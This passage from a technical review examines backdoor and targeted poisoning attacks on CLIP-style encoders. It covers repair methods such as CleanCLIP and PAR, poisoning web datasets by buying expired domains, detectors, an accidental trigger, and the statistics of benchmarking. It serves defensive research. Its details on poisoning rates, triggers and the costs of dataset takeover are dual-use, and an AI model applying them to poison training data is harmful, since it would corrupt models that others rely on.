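The attack results conflict with earlier ones as well. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 2023 paper reports no successful targeted attacks on RoCLIP with replacement in every second pass, while Zhang and colleagues report a 56.25% success rate. They don't give their RoCLIP settings, and they state the targeted poisoning rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. The SafeCLIP paper also says that a pass of SafeCLIP takes about as long as one of plain CLIP, but Zhang and colleagues found that SafeCLIP took three times as long as RoCLIP. They attribute this to the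 risky pairs, which make up about three-quarters of the data and go through training in both original and altered form.

An test in OTCCLIP avoids most of these problems because it changes one part of the method at a time. Replacing optimal transport with CLIP's ordinary whole-image matching lowered CIFAR-10 probe accuracy from 79.2% to 75.0% and raised the targeted attack's success rate from zero to 12.5%. Better matching seems to improve both accuracy and protection. This fits the evidence on pool size, since in each case a clean image ends up with a more suitable caption.

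### Repairing an encoder after training

Most people who use a linear probe didn't train the encoder, so they can't apply any of these defences. Bansal and colleagues proposed CleanCLIP to let them repair a finished model with a modest amount of clean data.

CleanCLIP fine-tunes the poisoned model for ten passes on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, about 3% of the original training data. It adds the ordinary CLIP loss to a second loss that, like SafeCLIP's separate training, matches each image and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The table shows how each loss affects a model with a patch backdoor.

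| Fine-tuning on clean pairs | Zero-shot clean accuracy | Zero-shot attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| CLIP loss only | 18.49% | 99.80% |
| Separate image and caption losses only | 13.05% | 0.90% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% |

Training on clean images with the CLIP loss alone leaves the backdoor in place, because none of those images contains the trigger and so nothing weakens the link between the patch and "banana". The separate losses reorganise the image features without using captions, which breaks that link but also damages the correct links between images and text. Using both kinds of loss removes most of the backdoor and keeps most of the accuracy.

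CleanCLIP reports the most direct test of how a repair affects a linear probe. A probe trained on the poisoned encoder gave the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered images. After the repair, a new probe did so for 3.73%, and clean accuracy stayed at 40%. Bansal and colleagues give the accuracy only to about the nearest percentage point, which could hide a small loss. They also report just one figure, for one attack, although they say the others behaved similarly. Even so, the repair appears to have almost no effect on the probe's clean accuracy in this case.

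The amount and source of the clean data matter. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still succeeded 53% of the time in zero-shot use. With 100,000 pairs from MS-COCO, attack success was 29.31% and clean accuracy was 15.03%, about four points below the unrepaired model's. After OpenAI's released CLIP was poisoned by fine-tuning, CleanCLIP with 250,000 pairs reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

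A user with enough labelled images can also retrain the encoder instead of freezing it. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50 clean labelled photographs from each ImageNet class. The patch backdoor disappeared, and clean accuracy was 40.86%, about the same as the probe's. With five photographs per class, the backdoor also disappeared, but accuracy was only 12.43%. Retraining the encoder is therefore a poor substitute for a probe when labels are scarce, which is when people most want to use a probe.

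### When the repair costs much more

Whether CleanCLIP can repair a poisoned model with little loss of accuracy depends on how the model was first trained. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, trained some models with the CLIP loss alone and others with the same two losses that CleanCLIP uses to repair a model. They poisoned 0.05% of the captioned pairs, and every backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time. They then ran CleanCLIP with many learning rates and kept the most accurate model with an attack success rate of at most 5%.

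| Pre-training data | Pre-training loss | Zero-shot accuracy before repair | Zero-shot accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | CLIP only | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million pairs | Both losses | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | CLIP only | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | Both losses | 23.86% | 13.05% |

The last model lost 45% of its accuracy. A likely reason is that it had already trained with the same separate losses that the repair uses. It learned to recognise an image and its altered copy as the same while the trigger was in its data, so more of that training doesn't force it to forget the trigger. The difference in batch size may also have contributed, since the models used 256 pairs for the CLIP loss and 128 for both losses.

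Training with the extra losses from the start doesn't prevent a backdoor if the data is poisoned. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the patch backdoor still succeeded 90.72% of the time. SafeCLIP uses similar losses with much better results because it keeps suspicious pairs out of the CLIP loss. A developer who adds the losses only to get better features may get a model that is harder to repair. Verma and colleagues also found that models trained with both losses remained hard to repair when the repair data contained a few poisoned pairs, while models trained with the CLIP loss alone could still be repaired.

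### Moving away from the poisoned model

In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) question why CleanCLIP works. For one backdoor, increasing the weight of the separate losses as much as a thousandfold hardly changed attack success. Tripling the learning rate, however, cut attack success from 89.1% to 16.8% and lowered zero-shot accuracy from 55.5% to 49.8%. They conclude that CleanCLIP removes backdoors mainly by moving the model away from its poisoned state, regardless of direction.

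Their own method, PAR, deliberately moves the features away from those of the poisoned model. It keeps a frozen copy of that model and measures the distance, *S*, between the old and new features of clean images. *S* is again two minus twice the cosine similarity, here averaged over the images. PAR calculates the same distance for captions. Fine-tuning lowers the CLIP loss on clean pairs and raises both distances until they reach 2.15, after which only the CLIP loss matters. A distance of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new features are almost at right angles to the old ones. Anyone who had already fitted a head to the poisoned encoder would have to retrain that head.

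In principle, PAR's loss can be satisfied without removing the backdoor. If every image and caption vector changed sign, *S* would reach its maximum of 4, but the similarities between images and captions would stay the same, so the backdoor would still work. A newly trained head would also perform as well as before, with the signs of its weights reversed. The evidence for PAR is therefore experimental, and it suggests that fine-tuning doesn't arrive at this solution.

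On OpenAI's ResNet-50 with a random-noise patch, PAR cut attack success from 99.2% to 6.3%, and CleanCLIP cut it to 14.5%. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.3% with PAR and to 53.0% with CleanCLIP. Accuracy fell more on a larger model, CLIP's ViT-L/14. PAR eliminated one backdoor there but reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%. CleanCLIP reduced accuracy to 68.7%, and the backdoor still worked 84.5% of the time.

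Clean data for a repair can also come from an image generator. With 250,000 synthetic pairs, PAR cut one backdoor's success rate on a smaller vision transformer from 99.1% to 15.9%, but zero-shot accuracy fell by nearly ten points. *InverTune* (2026) first tries to identify the attacker's label and reconstruct the trigger, then fine-tunes the model to remove the response to that trigger. Several teams, including Singh and colleagues, report backdoors that partly survive CleanCLIP or RoCLIP, and some of these also keep part of their effect after PAR.

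### Which defences have probe results

Most attack success rates for these defences come from zero-shot tests or from tests that don't specify a probe, even when the same paper reports linear-probe accuracy on clean data.

| Study | Clean accuracy of a probe | Attack success through a probe |
|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | Ten datasets | Not reported |
| SafeCLIP | Ten datasets | One additional attack, 0% |
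| OTCCLIP | Ten datasets | Not reported |
| CleanCLIP | ImageNet | 3.73% for the patch backdoor |
| Verma and colleagues on CleanCLIP | Zero-shot only | Zero-shot only |
| PAR | Zero-shot and image-text search only | Zero-shot and image-text search only |

The missing results matter less for targeted poisoning than for backdoors. Carlini and Terzis found that a targeted attack worked through a linear probe exactly when it worked zero-shot, so a defence that stops the zero-shot attack probably stops it through a probe too. For backdoors, zero-shot and probe results can differ widely. A defence might move triggered images away from the caption "a photo of a banana" while a newly trained probe still classifies them as bananas. CleanCLIP passed a linear-probe test for this with one patch trigger, but nobody seems to have run that test on PAR.

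SafeCLIP's only linear-probe test used an attack designed for encoders that learn from images alone. The attack adds triggers to images of the attacker's target class and leaves their correct captions in place. This is a sensible test because SafeCLIP also learns from images alone when it trains on its risky set. After the initial steps, 94.5% of the triggered images were in that set, and the attack never succeeded.

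Losses in zero-shot accuracy also don't reliably predict losses in probe accuracy. When RoCLIP replaced captions in every second pass, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%, but probe accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The replacement captions had weakened the match between images and text, but the image features remained almost as useful to a probe trained on labelled images. The 45% loss in zero-shot accuracy that Verma and colleagues found might likewise be much smaller for a probe, or it might reflect damage to the image encoder. Training a probe on their repaired models would settle the question and take little compute.

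## Observation of real web datasets and released models

In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned web images, for about $60. Carlini and Terzis's backdoors worked about half the time at that poisoning rate. Researchers looked for signs of such an attack and found none. A later team found a trigger in both their own model and a publicly available one, but nobody seems to have planted it.

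### How much of a dataset an outsider could change

Most large image-text datasets are lists of web links with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at an old link while the caption in the list stays the same.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured this weakness in ten datasets. The table shows five that people use to train CLIP-style models.

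| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Images at lapsed addresses | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

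For LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 200,000 images. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for $1,000, which doesn't match its table, but both sets of figures are high enough for the attacks that worked in experiments. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images on the day it was released.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the images after the change. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads of whole datasets, with at least 29 a month for Conceptual Captions. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on its own unpublished collection, so these figures don't apply to it.

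The attacker in this study can't write false captions, unlike the one in Carlini and Terzis's 2021 experiments. To see whether that matters, the team simulated an attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) whose existing captions suited the attack. They then trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which gave the targeted image the attacker's label 60% of the time in zero-shot classification. They didn't train a linear probe, but in the 2021 experiments, targeted attacks that worked in zero-shot classification also worked on linear probes.

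### How dataset keepers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six now do so: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

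The hash check stops this attack for anyone who turns it on, but it discards many good images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, since websites often resize and recompress images. Users who want the largest possible training set therefore have a strong incentive to leave the check off. The check also doesn't protect against images that were misleading from the start, because a matching hash proves only that the image is the one the dataset's curator saw. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

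LAION has since released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025). LAION removed 2,236 links by comparing them with lists of known illegal content, a method that wouldn't detect poisoned images.

### Looking for past attacks

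Because the weakness had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already exploited it. They looked for web addresses that had changed owners and now served different images.

The researchers examined every domain in Conceptual Captions that hosted more than ten images. One fitted the pattern of a poisoning attack, but its new owner was a domain speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect. They sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

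These results make a large attack by this route unlikely in either dataset up to 2022, but they can't exclude a small one. Three poisoned pairs were enough for a 40% success rate in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks on Conceptual Captions, and an attacker could have placed three images at an address below the search's ten-image cut-off. The search would also have missed a website owner who posted misleading pictures before the keeper compiled the list, since neither the owner nor the pictures would have changed.

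### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

A more general check uses the images' features instead of their addresses. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) train a CLIP model on the suspect data, poison included, and look for images in unusually sparse parts of its feature space.

They take a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure the distance from each image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with *k* set to 16. Call this distance *d*. A large *d* could just mean that the image belongs to a thinly populated subject, so one of their measures compares it with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours. For an image *q* with neighbours *o*, the score is

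$$
\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{d(q)}{d(o)}
$$

A clean image with a *d* of 0.33 would score 1.1 if its neighbours all had a *d* of 0.30. A poisoned image with a *d* of 0.90 and the same neighbours would score 3.

The trigger gives poisoned images similar features, so they form a tight cluster, but their surroundings are sparse within a random batch because it rarely contains more than one of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image has an 81% chance of being the only one in its batch, so its nearest neighbours are usually distant clean images. At a rate of 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, and a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours are probably poisoned too. Huang and colleagues found that the measure worked badly at this rate, but recovered almost completely when they raised *k* to 256, which is more than the number of poisoned images in the batch.

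They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The table gives results on Conceptual Captions for the score above.

| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with false captions | 99.86% | 96.42% |
| Patch on images that really show the target class | 97.10% | 71.48% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.88% | 88.43% |
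| Three triggers with different target labels | 98.74% | 86.16% |
| Targeted poisoning | 99.96% | 98.51% |

The vision transformer's features are clearly less useful for detection, possibly in part because some of the attacks barely worked on it. The patch on real target images, for example, succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training whatever encoder the developer wants.

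Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detection methods. These times exclude training the model that supplies the features, which takes about 100 GPU-hours.

Even with an AUC of 99.86%, most flagged images can be clean. Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned images. A cut-off that catches 95% of them also flags 0.25% of the clean images, or about 5,750, so only about one flagged image in 27 would be poisoned. The score is therefore better suited to discarding data in bulk than to proving that an attack took place.

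Removing training pairs in bulk lowers linear probe accuracy only a little. Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a closely related measure and trained new models on the rest. The patch backdoor's zero-shot success rate fell from 100% to zero, while average probe accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.9% to 57.7%. Across eight attacks, the change in this average ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.1. The ImageNet probe lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points every time, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the removal doesn't affect performance. They don't report attack success rates for the probes.

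### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also screened their copy of Conceptual Captions without adding any poison and looked through the highest-scoring images by hand. Many were "this image is no longer available" placeholders, still paired with the caption of the missing picture. This may explain why discarding outliers does so little harm.

They also found 798 near-identical pictures, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate in the main patch experiment. The caption is true, so these pictures aren't poison in the usual sense. But a model trained on one picture with one caption so many times may learn to respond to that picture regardless of what else is in the image.

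To test this, the team adjusted one of the cake pictures until it worked as a trigger, drawing ImageNet photographs towards the cake caption. On their own model, the trigger succeeded 92.38% of the time in zero-shot classification. When they repeated the test on a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, the success rate was 98.92%. OpenCLIP had trained that model on Conceptual 12M, whereas the count of 798 comes from the smaller dataset.

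An optimiser can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption, and the patterns succeeded 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The gap supports their explanation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the shark patterns started from random values, while the cake pattern started from a picture of a cake. Any good model should give that picture an embedding similar to that of a caption about a cake. Starting the control from a picture of a shark would have been a better test.

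An accidental trigger could affect anyone who trains a probe on such an encoder. Suppose a shop uses one to sort product photographs into toys, clothes and kitchenware. If the cake pattern dominates the features, a toy, a shirt and a saucepan with the same cake sticker would have nearly the same features, and the probe would put them in the same category, even though the shop has no "birthday cake" class. As with a planted backdoor, the shop wouldn't detect the problem by measuring clean accuracy and couldn't fix it by labelling its photographs correctly. Anyone who discovered the pattern could use it as a trigger without poisoning any data.

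Nobody seems to have tested whether the cake pattern still works when a linear probe is trained on the encoder. Planted patch backdoors still work with a new probe in some studies but not in others. The closest comparison is probably the model that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data, whose backdoor did still work. Researchers could test the cake pattern in an afternoon by adding it to the test images of an ordinary ImageNet probe.

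### Checking a model without its training data

Someone who downloads an encoder usually can't inspect its training set, so several recent methods examine the model itself. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on models they poisoned themselves.

CLIP-Inspector, a 2026 method from Jindal and colleagues, looks for backdoors by trying to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for one faint change that makes 1,000 unrelated images receive that class's label. This is hard for every class in a clean model but much easier for the attacker's class in a backdoored one, so the method flags any model in which one class is much easier than the rest. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Checking 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100.

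Most of those backdoors were in learned prompts, which don't affect a linear probe. In a smaller but more relevant test, Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on images with one of three overlaid patterns: random noise, a triangle or written text. CLIP-Inspector flagged all three models, and the triggers it reconstructed succeeded between 62.4% and 98.75% of the time. The method only needs a classifier's outputs, so a user could run it on an encoder with their own head attached, using the head's classes as the candidate targets. In the main experiments, the candidates always included the attacker's real target, an advantage that someone checking an encoder before choosing a task wouldn't have.

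The ten clean models in the main test all used OpenAI's released image encoder, unmodified. CLIP-Inspector classified nine as clean, which is weak evidence that the encoder has no backdoor. But Jindal and colleagues used these models as known clean examples and weren't screening the encoder for unknown backdoors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, ran their backdoor search on OpenAI's official CLIP and found something suspicious, an artificial word vector that makes the text encoder ignore the rest of a sentence. They attribute this to a general weakness of the model and not to an attack, and a linear probe doesn't use the text encoder. Their detector, which uses the same search, scored 89.90% on a combined measure of missed backdoors and false alarms over 3,600 models that they had fine-tuned themselves, half of them with backdoors. It compares a suspect model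 with one that they assume is clean, usually the official CLIP, so it can't establish that the official CLIP is clean.

Detectors can miss backdoors too. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) warns that poison designed to imitate the statistics of clean features may escape an encoder scan. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) instead checks each incoming image for a trigger while the encoder is in use. This could protect a deployed probe, but it does not show whether the encoder is safe to download.

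### The lack of confirmed cases

None of these studies identifies a deliberately poisoned CLIP-style encoder in real use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no targeted poisoning or backdoor attacks have occurred. These attacks hardly change clean accuracy, and a victim who notices one strange label has little reason to suspect the encoder. Outsiders can't search a private training set, and few people seem to have run detectors on public encoders. Indiscriminate poisoning would be much easier to notice, because an encoder with badly damaged features would do poorly on the first linear probe anyone trained on it.

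## How poisoned CLIP models are benchmarked

In the papers that introduced the defences RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, a targeted attack success rate of 0% means that none of 16 chosen images received the attacker's label, so the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Clean accuracy is more precise because it is measured on thousands of test images. However, it depends on how each team fitted its linear probe, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out a backdoor in the encoder.

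### The original probe protocol

Many later studies follow or adapt the procedure that Radford and colleagues described, which fits a probe for each of 27 datasets. Twelve of the datasets came from a 2019 study by Kornblith, Shlens and Le. Radford and colleagues added the other 15, which include traffic signs, satellite images, lymph-node slides and handwritten digits.

1. They ran every image through the frozen encoder and kept the features from its penultimate layer. For CLIP's vision transformers, these are the features before the linear projection into the space shared with text.
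2. They set some images aside for validation, using the dataset's own validation set if it had one and part of the training set otherwise.
3. They fitted a logistic regression at several values of λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights. The solver was L-BFGS, a standard optimiser for smooth functions, with a limit of 1,000 iterations.
4. They chose the λ with the best validation score, returned the validation images to the training set, fitted the head again and scored it on test images that no earlier step had used.

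The possible values of λ run from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶, with eight steps for each tenfold increase. Trying all 96 would be slow, so the search starts with seven widely spaced values and repeatedly halves the interval around the best one. This works well if accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls.

### The ten datasets in defence papers

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP use a smaller collection. *Supervision Exists Everywhere* (2021), which introduced a more data-efficient version of CLIP, started from the same 12 datasets, dropped a set of bird photographs that was no longer available, and replaced another dataset with ImageNet, leaving 11. Removing SUN397, a collection of scene images, gives the ten that Yang and colleagues list.

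| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 75,750 | 25,250 |
| Describable Textures | 47 | 3,760 | 1,880 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| Flowers102 | 102 | 2,040 | 6,149 |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 3,060 | 6,085 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 3,680 | 3,669 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
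| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The ten datasets all consist of ordinary photographs of objects, animals, plants, food or surfaces. If a defence damaged the features that matter for medical slides or satellite images, the ten-dataset average might not change. The ImageNet probe is trained on only 50 images per class, compared with about 1,281 in the original protocol, so ImageNet scores from the two protocols aren't comparable.

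### How each choice can change the result

The choice of features matters because projection can discard information. If the projection is a matrix *P*, a head with weights *w* on the projected features gives the score

$$
w^{\top}(P f(x))=(P^{\top}w)^{\top}f(x)
$$

A head on the features before the projection *P* can therefore reproduce any head *w* on the projected features by using the weights *P*ᵀ*w*. The reverse isn't true if *P* reduces the number of features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) fits its own head after the projection but takes its CLIP baseline from a study that used features from before it, so part of any difference in accuracy could come from the choice of layer.

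Attack success can also depend on which layer's features the probe uses. In the RoCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues say that varied captions ensure the poison affects the image encoder and not just the projection layers. An attack that changed only the projection might affect a probe on the projected features, but it would not affect a probe on the earlier features.

The choice of solver should matter less. The head's loss is convex, so solvers that run to convergence with the same penalty should produce the same predictions. But some teams stop after a fixed amount of training. *CyCLIP* (2022), a study of a modified CLIP loss, trains each head for 32 passes in batches of 16 with a fixed penalty. The flower classifier gets about 4,100 updates and the food classifier about 151,500, so the flower classifier may be further from its best fit.

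Teams also choose the penalty, λ, in different ways. *RedCaps* (2021), which introduced a dataset of captioned images from Reddit, holds out a random 10% of the training images. *CLOOB* (2021), a variant of CLIP, holds out half when a dataset has no validation set. With 20 flower images per class, that leaves ten for fitting the head during the search, and the best penalty for ten may not suit 20. *Supervision Exists Everywhere* reports some scores on the same images it used to choose λ, which tends to make those scores slightly too high.

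The penalty can determine whether a backdoor works without changing clean accuracy. Suppose an encoder gives every image two features. Of every 100 clean dogs, 90 lie at (1, 0) and ten at (0.1, 0.5). Cats lie at the opposite points, (−1, 0) and (−0.1, −0.5), in the same proportions. The trigger moves a dog to (0.3, −1). A head without an offset labels an image "dog" if its score is positive.

A very strong penalty makes the probe's weights point towards the average embedding of the clean dog images, while a very weak one makes them approach the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

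| Penalty | Direction of the weights | Clean accuracy | Score of the triggered dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | (0.91, 0.05) | 100% | 0.22 | Dog |
| Very weak | (1, 1.8) | 100% | −1.5 | Cat |

These two heads perform equally well on clean validation images. *CLOOB* breaks ties in favour of the strongest penalty, which would happen to block the backdoor here. With other features, the same rule could select a head on which a backdoor works.

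The choice of accuracy measure matters when classes differ in size. A head that correctly labels 855 of 900 roses and 55 of 100 orchids has an overall accuracy of 91% but an average per-class accuracy of 75%. Radford and colleagues use the per-class average for Flowers102, Caltech-101, pets and aircraft, while the RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers describe their scores simply as accuracy.

### What the main studies measured

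The following table compares studies that poison captioned data and also fit a classifier to the image features.

| Study | Pre-training data | Image encoder | Poisoning rate (captioned set) | Targets or models | Probe data | Attack success measured through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, targeted | 3 million or 15 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 1 to 512 pairs per target | 32 models | 50,000 ImageNet images | Zero-shot and probe |
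| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | 3 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 0.005% to 0.05% | 32 models per rate | 50,000 ImageNet images | Zero-shot and probe, but no probe rate given |
| Yang and colleagues, RoCLIP | 1 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 0.005% per target, 0.015% for the backdoor | 16 targets in one run | Ten datasets | Apparently zero-shot only |
| Yang and colleagues, SafeCLIP | Up to 3 million pairs | Mainly ResNet-50 | 0.05% to 0.15% | 16 targets, four backdoors | Ten datasets | Apparently zero-shot, plus a probe for one extra attack |
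| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million pairs | ResNet-50 | 0.05% | One target class | ImageNet | Zero-shot and probe |
| *BadCLIP* (2024) | OpenAI's weights, then 500,000 pairs | ResNet-50 | 0.3% | One target class | 50,000 ImageNet images | Zero-shot and probe |
| *BadCLIP++* | OpenAI's weights, then 500,000 pairs | Mainly ResNet-50 | 0.3% | One main target class | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and others | Zero-shot and probe |
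| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million pairs | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | 0.01% in the main patch test | Eight attacks | Seven datasets | Zero-shot only |
| Xiang and colleagues | OpenAI's weights | ViT-B/32 | Not given | Five attacks | CIFAR-10 | Zero-shot and a classifier on frozen features |

The defence papers rarely test attacks through a probe, and the attack studies usually do so on only one or two datasets.

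Poisoning rates are hard to compare across papers. The RoCLIP paper reports a rate of 0.005% per target, which comes to 0.08% of the training set for its 16 targets. The SafeCLIP paper reports 0.05% for targeted poisoning but does not specify whether this is the rate per target or the total for all 16. If it is per target, the total is 0.8%.

### Counting successes over 16 targets

With 16 target images, each image accounts for 6.25 percentage points of the attack success rate. Both defence papers report a rate of 93.75% for undefended CLIP, which means that 15 of the 16 attacks succeeded.

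If each attack had a probability *p* of success and the attacks were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶. Setting this to 5% gives

$$
p=1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 0.171
$$

A defence that really let through 17% of targeted attacks would therefore score 0% in about one test in 20. The next table gives two-sided 95% intervals from the Clopper–Pearson method, which Radford and colleagues also used to decide which models to count as tied. The upper limit for a score of 0% is slightly higher than 17% because a two-sided interval allows less room for error at each end.

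| Reported rate | Successful attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 16 | 0% to 20.6% |
| 12.5% | 2 of 16 | 1.6% to 38.3% |
| 37.5% | 6 of 16 | 15.2% to 64.6% |
| 93.75% | 15 of 16 | 69.8% to 99.8% |

The fall from 93.75% to zero is far too large for the choice of images to explain, but a difference between 12.5% and zero is weak evidence that one defence is better than another. If two equally good defences let through two attacks between them, both attacks would succeed against the same defence about 48% of the time. By the same one-sided calculation, a study would need 59 targets without a successful attack to show that the true rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

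These calculations assume independent attacks, but Yang and colleagues put all 16 targets into a single training run to save computing time. The targets share the same starting weights and the same order of training data, so an unusually resistant model could make many attacks fail together. If the outcomes of any two attacks in a run have a correlation of ρ, the 16 targets carry about as much information as

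$$
\frac{16}{1+15\rho}
$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 16 targets to 6.4, and the upper bound for a score of zero rises from 17% to roughly 37%. The real correlation is unknown, because estimating it requires several runs.

Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to measure how much backdoor strength varies between runs. In their tests of model size, it varied much less for the larger encoders. This suggests that results for a patch backdoor in a ResNet-50 are fairly stable, although a defence could make them less so.

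Backdoor tests give a more precise success rate for a single model because each model can classify many triggered images. For RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues added the patch to 300 ImageNet photographs, and none received the attacker's label. This puts the attack success rate for that model and patch below about 1%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. However, all 300 results depend on one training run. By the same calculation, a defence that works in the only run tested could still fail in up to 95% of runs.

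SafeCLIP has better evidence on this point. It kept attack success at or below 5% for four kinds of backdoor on each of four training sets. If all 16 combinations came from separate runs, frequent failures would be unlikely, though the results don't show what happens when the same experiment is repeated.

Clean accuracy has sampling error too. An ImageNet score of 33.2% on 50,000 test images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, and a score of 58.4% on 1,880 texture images has a margin of 2.2 points. These margins don't include differences between training runs, so we can't use them to establish that SafeCLIP's average gain of half a point over plain CLIP would recur if both models were retrained.

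### The unexplained flower scores

The Flowers102 results in the defence papers are surprisingly high. A plain CLIP model trained on one million pairs scored 99.5%, and one trained on three million scored 100%. On ImageNet, the same models scored 22.2% and 33.2%. In the original CLIP paper, OpenAI's ResNet-50, trained on 400 million pairs, scored 96.1% on Flowers102, and the much larger ViT-L/14 scored 99.2%.

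Flowers are relatively easy for a probe to classify, so a high score isn't suspicious in itself. *CyCLIP* is a useful comparison because it also trained a clean CLIP ResNet-50 on Conceptual Captions and used the same numbers of training and test flowers. The table shows its scores next to the SafeCLIP paper's clean baseline scores.

| Dataset | CLIP in *CyCLIP* | CLIP in the SafeCLIP paper | Difference (percentage points) |
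|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 83.5% | 100% | +16.5 |
| Pets | 57.7% | 58.8% | +1.1 |
| Aircraft | 28.0% | 28.5% | +0.5 |
| Caltech-101 | 79.8% | 80.2% | +0.4 |
| Food-101 | 54.4% | 54.8% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.9% | 54.7% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 77.8% | −0.5 |
| Textures | 59.0% | 58.4% | −0.6 |
| Cars | 20.0% | 18.8% | −1.2 |
| ImageNet | 35.9% | 33.2% | −2.7 |

The two models score within three points of each other on every dataset except flowers. On the 6,149 flower test images, a score of 83.5% means about 1,015 mistakes, while 100% means at most three if that score is rounded to one decimal place like the others in the table.

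The encoders don't seem to differ much on flowers, since their zero-shot scores were 13.7% in *CyCLIP* and 16.7% in the SafeCLIP paper. The SafeCLIP paper's RoCLIP model also scored 91.2% with a flower probe, well above CyCLIP's clean model, although it did worse than that model on the other nine datasets. The discrepancy therefore probably comes from how the teams fitted or scored the flower probe.

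A better solver could explain some of the difference in flower scores, because CyCLIP trains its flower classifier with so few updates. But Caltech-101, pets and textures also have small training sets, and their scores barely differ between the papers. The papers may also have split the flower photographs differently. Some studies use 4,093 for training and 2,463 for testing, although the SafeCLIP paper lists the same split sizes as CyCLIP.

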